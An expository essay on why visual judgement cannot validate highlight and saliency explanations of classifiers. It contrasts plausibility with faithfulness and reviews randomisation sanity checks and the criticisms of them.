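# The limits of human visual judgement for evaluating explanations without ground truth

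## What highlighted explanations are and why there is no correct answer to check them against

A machine-learning classifier takes an input, such as a molecule or a film review, and returns a label and a probability, but no reasons. A highlight explanation is meant to supply the reasons by marking the parts of the input, such as a few atoms or words, that drove the prediction. The method that produces the marks is called an explainer. Developers want the marks to help them decide whether to trust a model and catch systematic mistakes before deploying it, and both purposes fail if the marks are wrong. A common check is for a person, called the grader, to look at the marks and judge whether they make sense.

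For nearly all models trained on real data, nobody knows what the right marks are, so a grader can't reasonably rely on this check.

### A molecule and a review

Toxicologists use the Ames test to screen for mutagenic compounds, which cause genetic mutations, by exposing *Salmonella* bacteria to a compound. The MUTAG dataset contains molecules labelled by their mutagenic effect on these bacteria. A molecule can be represented as a graph, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and a graph neural network (GNN) is a model that takes graphs as input. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020, revised 2022) gives carbon rings and nitro groups (NO2) as the expected answer for MUTAG because they may make a molecule mutagenic. A grader can therefore check whether the explainer has marked them.

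Two data sets share the name. One holds 188 compounds and comes from a 1991 article by Debnath, Lopez de Compadre and colleagues, *Structure-activity relationship of mutagenic aromatic and heteroaromatic nitro compounds*. The other holds 4,337 molecules. Papers on explainers often use the larger set while citing the 1991 article, although *NICE* (2026), a recent paper on a new explainer, credits it to 2005 work by Kazius, McGuire and Bursi. The mix-up matters because chemists' conclusions about one set need not hold for the other.

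The second example is a classifier that labels short film reviews as positive or negative. Yuan and colleagues built a data set for this task, Graph-SST2, reasoning that judging a sentence, unlike judging chemistry, takes no expertise. Each text becomes a graph of words, about ten on average, with grammatical relations as the edges, though a text classifier can work just as well on a plain sequence of words. In one of their negative examples, the telling phrase is "has nothing fresh". Suppose the whole review is "The cast is likeable but the script has nothing fresh." If the explainer marks the last three words, most graders will accept the explanation.

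### From a trained model to a picture

A GNN works in layers. Each atom starts with a list of numbers that describe properties such as its element. In every layer, the network computes a message along each bond from the current numbers of the two atoms it joins. It then pools the messages arriving at each atom and combines the result with the atom's own numbers to produce new ones. After two layers, an atom's numbers depend on everything up to two bonds away, and each further layer extends this by one bond. To classify the molecule, the network merges all the atoms' numbers into one list and computes the label from it.

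The best-known explainer for such models comes from Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*. Their method takes a finished GNN and one of its predictions, and searches for a small explanatory subgraph that would lead the GNN to the same prediction. Formally, it looks for the subgraph $G_S$, with node features $X_S$, that has the highest mutual information with the prediction $Y$:

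$$\max_{G_S} \; MI(Y, (G_S, X_S)) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S, X = X_S)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The GNN's weights no longer change, so $H(Y)$ is constant, and the task is to find the subgraph for which the GNN's output is least uncertain. Trying every subgraph is impractical because the average molecule in the larger MUTAG set has about 31 bonds, which have more than two billion subsets. GNNExplainer therefore gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights step by step to preserve the prediction, while a penalty pushes the total weight down. The result is an attribution, a list with one importance score per edge.

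Yuan and colleagues describe other ways that explainers compute their scores. Some measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the input, some divide up the output score by working backwards through the layers, and some fit a simple model to the GNN's behaviour around one example.

To turn attribution scores into a picture, someone has to choose a threshold or keep the top few scores, and the model does not determine where the cut should fall. Ying and colleagues capped their explanations at a size of 10 on real data, whereas *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022), which proposes a rival method, ran GNNExplainer on MUTAG with 15 edges. For chemistry, Ying and colleagues also suggest keeping only the largest connected piece, because a functional group ought to be connected. This is sensible, but it may bias the picture towards what a chemist expects before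 any grader sees it. For text, the explainer likewise scores each word, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring words or the best continuous phrase as the rationale.

All of these explainers are applied to a model after it has been trained, so researchers call them post hoc. A self-explaining model has the selection built in, with one component picking out some words of the review and another predicting the sentiment from those words alone. A predictor that received only "nothing fresh" therefore cannot have used "likeable". But the selecting component received the whole review, and the highlight does not show why it picked those words or which of them the predictor relied on.

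### What "ground truth" refers to

Researchers use "ground truth" to mean three different things. The first is the correct label, such as whether the compound was mutagenic in the laboratory or whether the reviewer disliked the film. The second is the evidence a competent person would cite for that label, such as a nitro group or the phrase "nothing fresh". The third is the parts of the input that the model used to reach its prediction. An explanation of the model has to match the parts the model used, but a grader can compare it only with the evidence a person would cite.

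The label is the easiest to obtain but the least helpful for checking an explanation, because we can use it only to check whether the prediction was right, and a model can make a correct prediction for a bad reason.

Even in MUTAG, which the field treats as a model case, the evidence a person would cite is weaker than it looks. All 188 compounds in the 1991 article are nitro compounds, so a nitro group cannot distinguish the 125 that the chemistry survey *Literature Review* (2022) lists as highly active from the 63 with little or no activity. Debnath and colleagues found that activity depended mainly on hydrophobicity (how far a compound prefers oil to water) and the energy of the molecule's lowest unoccupied orbital, which affects how readily it accepts an electron. These are properties of whole molecules, so it is hard to see which atoms a grader should expect to find circled. They also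 found that compounds with three or more fused rings were much more potent than those with one or two, so the number of rings and how they join matter.

Chemists and computer scientists disagree about the other candidates too. *A systematic investigation of molecular encoding methods for drug property predictions* (2026) treats a ring as supporting the activity of nitro and aromatic amine groups, not as a warning sign by itself. Ying and colleagues count the amino group (NH2) among the known causes. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* rejects it, arguing that amino groups need activation by enzymes to reach full potency and that the 1991 data exclude tests with such activation. But the experiments in that paper use the 4,337 molecules, and according to *Global Concept Explanations for Graphs by Contrastive Learning* (2024), Kazius and colleagues name aromatic amines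 as mutagenic, along with azides and epoxides. One well-informed grader would therefore accept a highlighted amino group that another would count as an error.

Even if the chemists agreed, their answer might not match what the model uses. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* calls a nitro group on a benzene ring the only discriminative pattern in the data, but its counts cast doubt on that claim. The pattern appears in 448 of the 2,401 mutagens and 83 of the 1,936 non-mutagens. A model that relied only on this pattern would label 2,301 of the 4,337 molecules correctly, or 53 per cent, which is worse than calling every molecule mutagenic (55 per cent). Any GNN that does a useful job on the full data must be using something else as well, and a grader who looks only for nitro groups on rings cannot recognise it.

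Sometimes there may be nothing to highlight. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) describes a GNN trained on MUTAG that seemed to predict "non-mutagenic" by default and to switch only when a molecule contained enough nitro groups. The method found no special pattern for the non-mutagenic class. If that reading is right, the correct explanation of a "non-mutagenic" prediction is that the molecule didn't have enough nitro groups. An explainer that returns a subgraph for every prediction will still mark some atoms, and a grader may well think of a reason why those atoms matter.

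### Why the developer does not know either

Even the people who built the model don't have the correct answer, although they can print every weight and every intermediate number. The weights were learned in training, not written as rules, and carry no labels such as "nitro detector". Message passing also mixes each atom's numbers with those of its neighbours, and the final list draws on every atom in the molecule, so in a literal sense the GNN used all of it. To say that some parts mattered more than others, the developer has to compare the prediction with what the GNN would have returned if those parts had been missing or different, and there are many ways to set up that comparison.

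The parts of an input also don't always make separate contributions. Ying and colleagues point out that an edge in a graph may matter only when another path closes a cycle with it, so adding up individual contributions misrepresents what happened. The review has the same problem on a smaller scale. "Fresh" alone is praise and "nothing" alone is not obviously praise or criticism, so it is unclear how word scores should divide the credit for "nothing fresh".

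A model's high accuracy does not show which words it relies on. Yuan and colleagues note that different models may capture different relationships and still perform about equally well. One sentiment classifier might depend on "nothing fresh", while another with the same accuracy depends mostly on "but", because reviewers who write "but" tend to go on to complain. The correct highlights for the two models differ even though the review, label and prediction are the same, so no single set of reference highlights attached to the data could be used to check both.

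Researchers can get closer to a correct answer by making artificial data in which a planted pattern determines the label. Yuan and colleagues call this pattern only a reasonable approximation to the truth, because a trained GNN may not have learned the intended relationship.

### Grading by eye in research papers

Papers that introduce an explainer usually include a figure showing the new method's highlights beside those of competing methods for a few inputs. The figure in *GNNExplainer* is typical. For a MUTAG molecule, it shows the new method's subgraph beside one from a gradient-based method and one from attention weights, which are scores that some GNNs compute for their edges when making a prediction. The text says that GNNExplainer "correctly identifies" the carbon ring, NH2 and NO2, and faults the other two methods for missing the ring. "Correctly" here means in agreement with chemistry.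 If the GNN had not used rings, the competitors' pictures would have been better. The attention weights also came from a separate network, because the attention method works only on models with attention, so some of the difference between the pictures could be due to a difference between the two models.

The same paper applies GNNExplainer to predictions about Reddit discussion threads, where each node is a user and each edge a reply. In question-and-answer threads, GNNExplainer marked two or three users with links to many others. Ying and colleagues write that this makes sense, because such threads typically have two or three experts who answer many questions. It does make sense, but a reader could come up with this kind of account for many different pictures after seeing them. Ying and colleagues also score the methods numerically on graphs with planted patterns.

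Yuan and colleagues raise three objections to this kind of grading. They argue that a visual judgement is not fully trustworthy without ground truth. It is also slow, because somebody has to study the result for every input, and it depends on the grader's subjective understanding, which makes comparisons between methods unfair. They state these points briefly and do not measure how much graders disagree, but the time grading would take can be estimated. Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, generated about two million explanations to compare eight explainers. At ten seconds each, one grader would need more than 5,500 hours to look at them all.

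The missing ground truth is a deeper objection than the others. More money would pay for more graders, and clear instructions with several opinions per picture would reduce the subjectivity, but neither would provide a ground truth. Even if a thousand toxicologists agreed perfectly, they would only establish what toxicologists regard as good evidence, and the GNN might still have used something else.

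The survey does not entirely avoid this difficulty. Yuan and colleagues insist that an explanation should identify what is important to the model, not to people. They then show two molecules from a data set on which compounds pass from the blood into the brain, where the explainer had marked a chain and a ring of carbon and nitrogen. They note that non-experts cannot tell what these mean, and conclude that the sentiment graphs are more suitable for evaluating explainers. The sentiment graphs are easier to grade, but a reader who sees at a glance that "has nothing fresh" is negative still doesn't know whether the classifier used the phrase.

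Recent work has not solved the problem. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, calls the absence of ground truth the "deepest difficulty" in explaining GNNs, and says that telling a faithful explanation from one that is merely plausible to a human is an unsolved problem. Nerini and colleagues also say there is no consensus on what a good graph explanation is, and warn that a model may have learned different patterns from the ones people have labelled. *NICE*, from August 2026, still uses the nitro and amino groups in the 4,337 molecules as its ground-truth explanations.

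## Looking right to a person and being true of the model

A grader who accepts "nothing fresh" as the reason for a negative label has judged whether the explanation is convincing, but the developer needs to know whether it is correct. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Much later work has adopted these definitions.

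Plausibility depends on who judges the explanation. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a layperson may find a medical explanation convincing because it is full of technical terms, while a doctor notices that the reasoning is flawed. Faithfulness depends on the model, so it can change if the developer retrains the model, but not if graders change their minds.

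Researchers can measure plausibility directly by asking people to rate an explanation, or by asking them to mark the important parts of the input and then calculating the overlap with the explainer's marks. A common overlap score divides the number of parts that both marked by the number that either marked. If a person marks "has nothing fresh" and the explainer marks "nothing fresh", the score is 2/3.

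Faithfulness is harder to measure without a ground truth. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, existing tests rely on three assumptions: that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way; that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar; and that some parts of the input matter more than others, with each part contributing independently. Tests of highlights rely on the third assumption, which poorly fits phrases such as "nothing fresh". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness "an open validation problem", because different tests rely on different assumptions and can disagree.

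Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation leaves out some of the process it describes, so a strict standard would fail every explainer. A workable standard for a highlight is that it marks the parts of the input that mattered most to the prediction.

### Four explanations of one review

Two imaginary classifiers both correctly label the review "The cast is likeable but the script has nothing fresh." as negative. One relies on the phrase "nothing fresh". The other relies on the full stop, because negative reviews in its training data usually ended in a full stop and positive ones in an exclamation mark.

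| What the classifier relies on | What the explainer marks | Plausible? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "nothing fresh" | "nothing fresh" | Yes | Yes |
| the full stop | "nothing fresh" | Yes | No |
| the full stop | the full stop | No | Yes |
| "nothing fresh" | "The cast" | No | No |

The grader sees the review, the label and the marks. "Nothing fresh" looks like an equally good explanation whichever classifier produced the label, so the grader will approve it for both classifiers, even though it is wrong for one of them.

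The explainer correctly highlights the full stop, because the classifier is faulty and will label an enthusiastic review negative if it ends with one. Most graders would find the highlight absurd and conclude that the explainer is broken. A developer who believed the explanation could fix the classifier before release, but one who chose between explainers by eye would probably discard the explainer that revealed the problem.

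Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the explanation shown with it reflects the model's reasoning. In an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani, law students trusted a bail model more when explanations hid its unfair features.

### The argument against grading by eye

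The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A grader judges a highlight by comparing it with the reasons the grader would give.
2. A model can predict accurately for other reasons.
3. Therefore, a highlight's agreement with the grader does not show that it agrees with the model.

The best evidence for the first premise comes from Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*. They showed people photographs with a heat map of the regions that influenced an image classifier, and asked which of two labels the classifier had chosen. A second group answered without the heat map, and other participants outlined the regions they considered important for each label. The theory is that people begin with an expectation about the classifier, then shift towards the label for which they would have drawn something like the heat map:

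$$P(c \mid e, x) \propto p(e \mid c, x)\, P(c \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $e$ is the heat map and $c$ is a label. The term $P(c \mid x)$ is the expectation without a heat map, taken from the second group's answers. The term $p(e \mid c, x)$ increases as the heat map more closely resembles the outlines people drew for that label.

Across 89 photographs, the theory's predictions of how often people would guess the classifier's choice correlated at 0.86 with how often they did. Some of that agreement must come from the expectations alone. But the full theory predicted the answers better than the expectations alone did, so people seem to compare the heat map with their own reasons. This support is indirect because the participants were guessing labels, not grading explanations.

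Grading instructions often explicitly ask graders to compare a highlight with what they would have chosen themselves. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), which deals with hate speech, has graders consider whether they would select similar words and give the top score to highlights that closely match a human's choice. A careful grader could try to set personal reasons aside, but would have nothing else in the picture to compare the highlight with.

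For the second premise, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested in *UNMASK* whether text classifiers rely on superficial patterns. In one of their data sets, MNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They found ten patterns that went with particular labels, such as negation in the second sentence or many words in common. They then had a language model rewrite examples to remove a pattern while preserving the meaning. If the classifier's probability for the associated label dropped, they counted the pattern as one the classifier used. The classifier BERT used nine of the ten, and a related one, RoBERTa, used six. Neither used one particular pattern, even though it was among those most strongly associated with a label, so finding a pattern in the data does not show that a model uses it.

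When the test was repeated on a data set of toxic online comments, both classifiers relied on at least nine of the ten patterns found, and six of the ten contained words for identity groups. BERT was right on nearly 93 per cent of comments overall, but on only 59 per cent for the worst combination of identity group and label. A grader judging the model by its overall accuracy would have had no reason to suspect this.

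So the second premise is true of some widely used models, but not to the same extent everywhere. On two collections of film reviews, Ravuru and Srivastava found that BERT relied on none of the 13 patterns they could test. They expected this because sentiment words bear directly on the task, whereas negation doesn't necessarily indicate contradiction. The test covered a few word patterns and a single training run on each collection, so it could have missed a quirk like the full stop.

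The conclusion follows from the premises, but it only rules out treating the grader's approval as proof. The approval could still be good evidence.

### How much evidence a convincing highlight provides

The strongest reply to the argument is that an accurate model probably uses the same evidence people use. A review is negative because of what the critic wrote, so a classifier that ignored those words would struggle to label the review correctly. If the model probably relies on "nothing fresh", then an explanation that highlights that phrase is probably faithful.

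Many evaluations depend on this reply without stating it. A catalogue of evaluation methods from DFKI, a German AI research centre, calls it the central assumption behind scoring explanations against reference answers. The catalogue mentions a recommendation to use only inputs that the model classifies correctly and confidently. This excludes some bad cases, but a model that relies on the full stop can still be correct and confident.

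The reply has some support in medical text. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?* (2025) compared a model's highest-attention words with the words people marked in 2,446 reports. The overlap was higher when the model was right. But attention weights are an uncertain guide to what a model used, so this result is suggestive at best.

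Results on images go against the reply, at least for the most accurate models. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) used an online game to map the regions that people consider useful for recognising an object, then compared these maps with maps for hundreds of image classifiers. Among weaker classifiers, the more accurate ones had maps more like the human ones. At the peak, the classifiers' maps explained about half the variance in the human maps. Similarity then fell steeply as more accurate classifiers began to exploit cues such as background textures and labels in the picture. The same group's *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022) had found a similar decline across 84 models. The classifiers' maps in the 2025 study came from a gradient-based explainer, so some of the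 decline could be due to the explainer doing worse on newer models.

Bayes' rule shows what the reply needs. Let $F$ mean that an explanation is faithful and $L$ that it looks right to the grader. Then

$$P(F \mid L) = \frac{P(L \mid F)\,P(F)}{P(L \mid F)\,P(F) + P(L \mid \text{not } F)\,P(\text{not } F)}$$

In an invented example, 50 out of 100 explanations are faithful, and a grader approves those that look right, including 80 per cent of the faithful ones. If only 20 per cent of the unfaithful ones look right, the grader approves 40 faithful explanations and 10 unfaithful ones, so an approved explanation has a 0.80 probability of being faithful, up from 0.50 before grading. But if 70 per cent of the unfaithful ones look right, the grader approves 40 faithful explanations and 35 unfaithful ones, and the probability rises only to 0.53. The grader recognises faithful explanations equally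 well in both cases, but is convinced by unfaithful ones more often in the second.

There are good reasons to expect that rate to be high. Jacovi and Goldberg describe systems that learn to write explanations from human examples, and those explanations could sound convincing whatever the model did. Some explainers return much the same picture even after someone replaces the model's weights with random ones. Choosing explainers by eye makes the problem worse, because it favours methods whose mistakes look good.

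Nobody can directly measure how often plausible explanations are unfaithful on ordinary data, since that would require knowing which explanations are unfaithful. The indirect evidence gives little reason to think that plausible explanations tend to be faithful. *Disagreeing Rationales* reports a weak negative correlation (−0.28) between how well importance scores matched people's highlights and comprehensiveness, a common faithfulness score that measures how much the prediction changes when the words scored as important are removed. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) gave image models a known shortcut and tried several ways of training them to use the intended evidence. The training methods improved plausibility more consistently than faithfulness, and the paper concludes that faithfulness cannot be inferred from plausibility in that setting.

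Even where the reply is right, it has a further problem. Suppose a developer is already 90 per cent sure that the classifier uses the words a person would cite. An explainer that ignored the classifier and always marked those words would then be faithful 90 per cent of the time, and all of its highlights would look right. After seeing one, the developer should still be 90 per cent sure, because that confidence came entirely from the assumption about the model. The explainer would also miss the remaining 10 per cent of cases, which are the ones a developer most needs to find.

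### Plausibility as a goal in its own right

Some people want plausible explanations for reasons unrelated to measuring faithfulness. An explanation is useful only if people understand it, and a highlight that fits what they know is easy to understand. A plausible explanation also makes people more willing to accept a prediction. For some purposes, plausibility may be enough. A student learning to solve 2x + 5 = 15 benefits from clear steps whether or not the model followed them.

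Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argue in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* that whether to prioritise faithfulness or plausibility depends on the application. They discuss large language models that explain their own answers, and warn that a doctor who accepts an unfaithful explanation could choose the wrong treatment. They also think demand for user-friendly products is pushing developers towards plausibility, possibly at the expense of faithfulness.

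Jin and colleagues (2023) make the most thorough case against plausibility as a goal, in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (XAI is explainable AI). They cite a review of papers that introduced new explainers between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 that included a numerical evaluation, 68 used plausibility, more than any other criterion. Jin and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using plausibility to evaluate or optimise explainers. For most of the argument they assume that the explainer is already reasonably faithful, so their objections would remain even if someone solved the problem of measuring faithfulness.

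They begin with understanding, using the example of a classifier that tells bees from flies by the flowers around them. A heat map that highlights the flowers is puzzling by itself. If a caption adds that the model is using the flowers, a person can understand what it did and still think it a bad way to recognise a bee. Plausible features make an explanation easier to understand, but so does explaining implausible features better.

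Their argument about transparency is less convincing. They draw a causal diagram in which plausibility depends on the explanation and on human knowledge, while faithfulness depends on the explanation and on the model. They infer that the two are independent once the explanation is fixed, and that plausibility therefore cannot indicate faithfulness. But a grader wants to know which of many explanations to believe, and plausibility and faithfulness could still be correlated across those explanations. The diagram can't settle whether they are, because that is an empirical question.

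The objection about trust is stronger. Jin and colleagues call a plausible explanation of a wrong prediction a misleading explanation. If a classifier wrongly labels the example review positive and the explainer highlights "likeable", the highlight makes sense as a reason for the label and may be faithful, but it also makes the mistake more persuasive.

Jin and colleagues examined whether plausible explanations make people accept a model's advice, using data from 35 neurosurgeons who graded brain tumours from scans. Each surgeon made an initial judgement, saw the model's suggestion with a heat map, and then made a final decision. The surgeons also rated how closely the heat map matched their clinical judgement. The average rating was 6.5 out of 10 when the final decision agreed with the model and 3.8 when it did not. Jin and colleagues read this as evidence of the effect, but it could partly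 run the other way, since a surgeon who already agreed with the model had a reason to rate its heat map highly.

Accepting more advice doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. Suppose a person accepts the model's answer with probability $p$, regardless of whether it is right, and otherwise relies on their own judgement. If the model's accuracy is $A$ and the person's is $H$, then on average their joint accuracy is

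$$pA + (1-p)H$$

If a person accepts a model's suggestions at the same rate whether they are right or wrong, and otherwise uses their own answer, the pair's accuracy can never exceed that of its better member. With invented accuracies of 80 per cent for the model and 70 per cent for the person, accepting 90 per cent of all suggestions gives 79 per cent, slightly worse than the model alone. If the person instead accepts 90 per cent of the right suggestions and only 30 per cent of the wrong ones, joint accuracy rises to about 87 per cent. Jin and colleagues prove that, in general, the pair can be more accurate than either member only if an explanation's plausibility is related to whether the prediction is correct.

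Their findings on that relationship are mixed. One of their studies found no significant difference in plausibility between right and wrong predictions on two medical tasks, while another found correlations of around 0.3 to 0.4 between plausibility and the quality of the model's decisions. They also compared 16 explainers on the brain scans and found that those with higher average plausibility produced more misleading explanations. This is almost to be expected, because an explainer that makes everything look more plausible will make the errors look more plausible too, unless it treats them differently.

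Jin and colleagues accept that training a model to produce human-like explanations may improve the model, because it may learn to use better evidence, but that changes the model rather than the explainer. They compare an explainer to a microscope, which isn't made better by showing people what they expected to see. They would keep plausibility as a means to another goal, such as helping a user spot wrong predictions, and judge the explainer by whether it achieves that goal.

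### Usefulness for action

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (May 2026), Orgad, Barez and colleagues make a broader version of this proposal, covering all research that tries to explain models. They argue that such research should be judged by its actionability, meaning how far its findings lead people to decisions they would not otherwise have made, with aims such as better performance or safety. They assess a proposed action by how precisely the researchers specify it (concreteness) and how good the evidence is that it works (validation). For the classifier that relies on full stops, "this could help with debugging" would score poorly on both. Researchers would score well if they removed the final punctuation from the training reviews, retrained the classifier and showed that it now handles calm praise correctly.

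Actionability is a third property because the other two don't guarantee it. A faithful account of a model's calculations may be too technical to act on, and a highlight of "nothing fresh" may look right to everyone without helping them decide what to do. Herrewijnen and colleagues discuss actionability for explanations that language models write about themselves. They say that it complements faithfulness but can't replace it, and that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Yet they also suggest treating these self-written explanations as arguments for a person to evaluate, even when their faithfulness is doubtful. These positions are compatible if the person can check the argument independently. A doctor can check whether a cited symptom supports a diagnosis without knowing how the model reached it, but can't check a highlight this way if it is meant to show what the model used.

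An explanation can also be useful without being faithful to the model, as an invented example from Jacovi and Goldberg shows. Their explainer highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the predictions with the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Orgad and colleagues argue that successful actions are evidence that a finding reflects how the model really behaves, but this depends on the action. Better decisions by users could come from a signal like the one in this example, whereas changing the final punctuation and seeing the predicted label change would directly support the claim that the classifier relies on that punctuation.

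## Explanations that look the same when the model has learned nothing

Suppose a developer replaces every weight in the review classifier with a random number, erasing everything it learned in training, then runs the explainer again on "The cast is likeable but the script has nothing fresh." If the explainer still marks "nothing fresh", its marks don't depend on what the classifier learned, so the original marks weren't evidence of that learning either.

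An explanation of what a model learned must change when someone removes that learning. A developer can test this by comparing the explainer's output on the model with its output on a copy that has had its learning removed. The test needs no ground truth because the developer doesn't have to know which words either model used.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this condition into two randomisation tests, one on a network's weights and one on its training labels. They worked with image classifiers, where the explanation is a saliency map. This is an attribution with one score per pixel, usually viewed as a heat map.

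### The two tests

The weight test compares the map for a trained network with the map for a network of the same design whose weights are random. Adebayo and colleagues mostly did this in stages. They reset the layer nearest the output to random values and recomputed the map, then reset the next layer down as well, and continued until no learned weights remained. For Inception v3, a large network trained to recognise objects in the ImageNet photographs, this took 17 stages. They did the same with smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (items of clothing). In a second version they reset one layer at a time and kept the learned weights in the others, to see which layers the map depended on.

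For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 0 might carry the label 7, and trained a new network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95 per cent of the training images. The network could only do this by memorising the images, and it did no better than guessing on new ones. The researchers then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. Training had shaped the weights of both networks, but only the one with correct labels had learned how digits relate to their labels. In the researchers' example of medical scans, a map that stays the same when the network is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses never explained how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

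### Which methods passed

| Method | How it scores a pixel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How much a small change in the pixel would change the score for the predicted class | Passed |
| GradCAM | How strongly the last convolutional layer responds around the pixel, weighted by the effect on the class score | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | The gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the layers | Failed |
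| Guided GradCAM | The product of GradCAM and guided backpropagation | Failed |
| Gradient × input | The gradient multiplied by the pixel's value | Depends on the measure |
| Integrated gradients | The gradient averaged over images between a blank one and the real one, multiplied by the pixel's difference from blank | Depends on the measure |

In the weight test, the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same no matter how much of the network Adebayo and colleagues reset. Guided backpropagation produces crisper, more attractive maps than the plain gradient, so a grader choosing between the two by eye would probably pick the method that failed the test.

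Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no classifier or training data, so it can't explain a prediction. Yet its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation and its variants. The edges often fell on the labelled object, so a grader who saw a bird's outline under the label "bird" could easily mistake it for an explanation. The equivalent for film reviews would be a program that marks every word in a review that appears on a fixed list of sentiment words.

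Adebayo and colleagues show how a network with random weights can produce an explanation that shows edges. Their example is a tiny network that slides a filter of 3 × 3 weights across the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which filter positions around it gave a positive result. In an even patch of sky, that pattern is the same everywhere, so every pixel has the same gradient. At the edge of a wing, the pattern changes, and so does the gradient. This happens whatever the filter's weights are. Adebayo and colleagues suggest, more tentatively, that something similar may happen in networks with many such layers.

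### Where the eye and the numbers disagreed

Adebayo and colleagues used four measures of how similar two maps were. Two were rank correlations, which compare how the maps order the pixels by importance, once with the signs of the pixels' scores and once without. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness and contrast patch by patch, and the fourth compares the directions of edges.

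These scores conflicted for integrated gradients and gradient × input. In a test photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline remained visible in both maps after several stages of randomisation. The rank correlation without signs, the SSIM and the comparison of edges all indicated that the maps were still similar to the originals, but the rank correlation with signs fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

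An invented example with four pixels shows how this can happen. Suppose the scores are +4, +3, −2 and −1 before randomisation, and +4, −3, +2 and −1 afterwards. If the signs are ignored, the pixels are in the same order both times and the rank correlation is 1. If the signs are included, the correlation falls to 0.2, because the second pixel now counts against the label and the third now supports it. A heat map that shows only the size of each score would look the same before and after randomisation.

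The persistent outline comes from multiplying the gradient by the input. MNIST images have a background of zeros, and zero times any gradient is zero, so the map can only be nonzero where the digit is. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake such maps for legitimate ones even when they came from the network trained on shuffled labels. They did not test this with graders, so it is their own judgement of the pictures.

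Whether integrated gradients fails the randomization check depends on how people read the map. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the method's inventors, showed in 2018 that it passes if the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions, as Binder, Weber and colleagues point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). This is a fair defence for developers who use the signs, but it doesn't help those who only look at where the map is bright.

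### Objections to the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images could have produced some of the failures. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network should use the digit and a random network may respond to it too. The two maps could then look alike even if both are correct. Many ImageNet photographs have the same problem because they show a single object in the centre.

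They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should use different parts of the image from an untrained one. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from cut ones. In another, they paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for trained and untrained networks, and for the paired photographs it highlighted the one that determined the label. It did as well as the plain gradient on these tasks.

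In their example maps, Yona and Greenfeld give good evidence that guided backpropagation does not ignore the network altogether. They accept the condition behind the tests but think it may be too weak to distinguish between methods. Still, on an ordinary digit, the map from guided backpropagation looks much the same whether or not the network has learned anything. Even if both maps are correct, a developer can't use them to tell which network has learned something.

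The results may not carry over to other kinds of input either. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran the checks on text classifiers in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* and found that the conclusions about images did not transfer directly. They also confirmed that multiplying by the input carries the input's own patterns into the map.

Binder and colleagues object to ranking explainers by how much their maps change. Several of them helped to invent layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that scores poorly on such rankings, but their argument can be checked on its merits. For a patch at the same place in two maps, $A$ and $B$, the SSIM multiplies a term that compares the average scores by the fraction

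$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A, B) + c}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + c}$$

where $\mathrm{var}$ is the variance of the scores within a patch, $\mathrm{cov}$ is the covariance, which measures how far the two maps rise and fall together, and $c$ is a constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and the fraction shrinks towards zero. The SSIM then reports that the maps are very different, which counts as a good result. An explainer that returned fresh noise every time would come out near the top. Gradients in deep networks do resemble noise, so part of the plain gradient's success may have come from this.

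Binder and colleagues also show that resetting a network's top layers preserves much of its behaviour. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, whether their weights are learned or random. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy numbers past a layer unchanged. After Binder and colleagues reset one layer of such a network, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes still correlated with the original scores. A faithful map should then stay partly the same, and an explainer could score better only by becoming less faithful.

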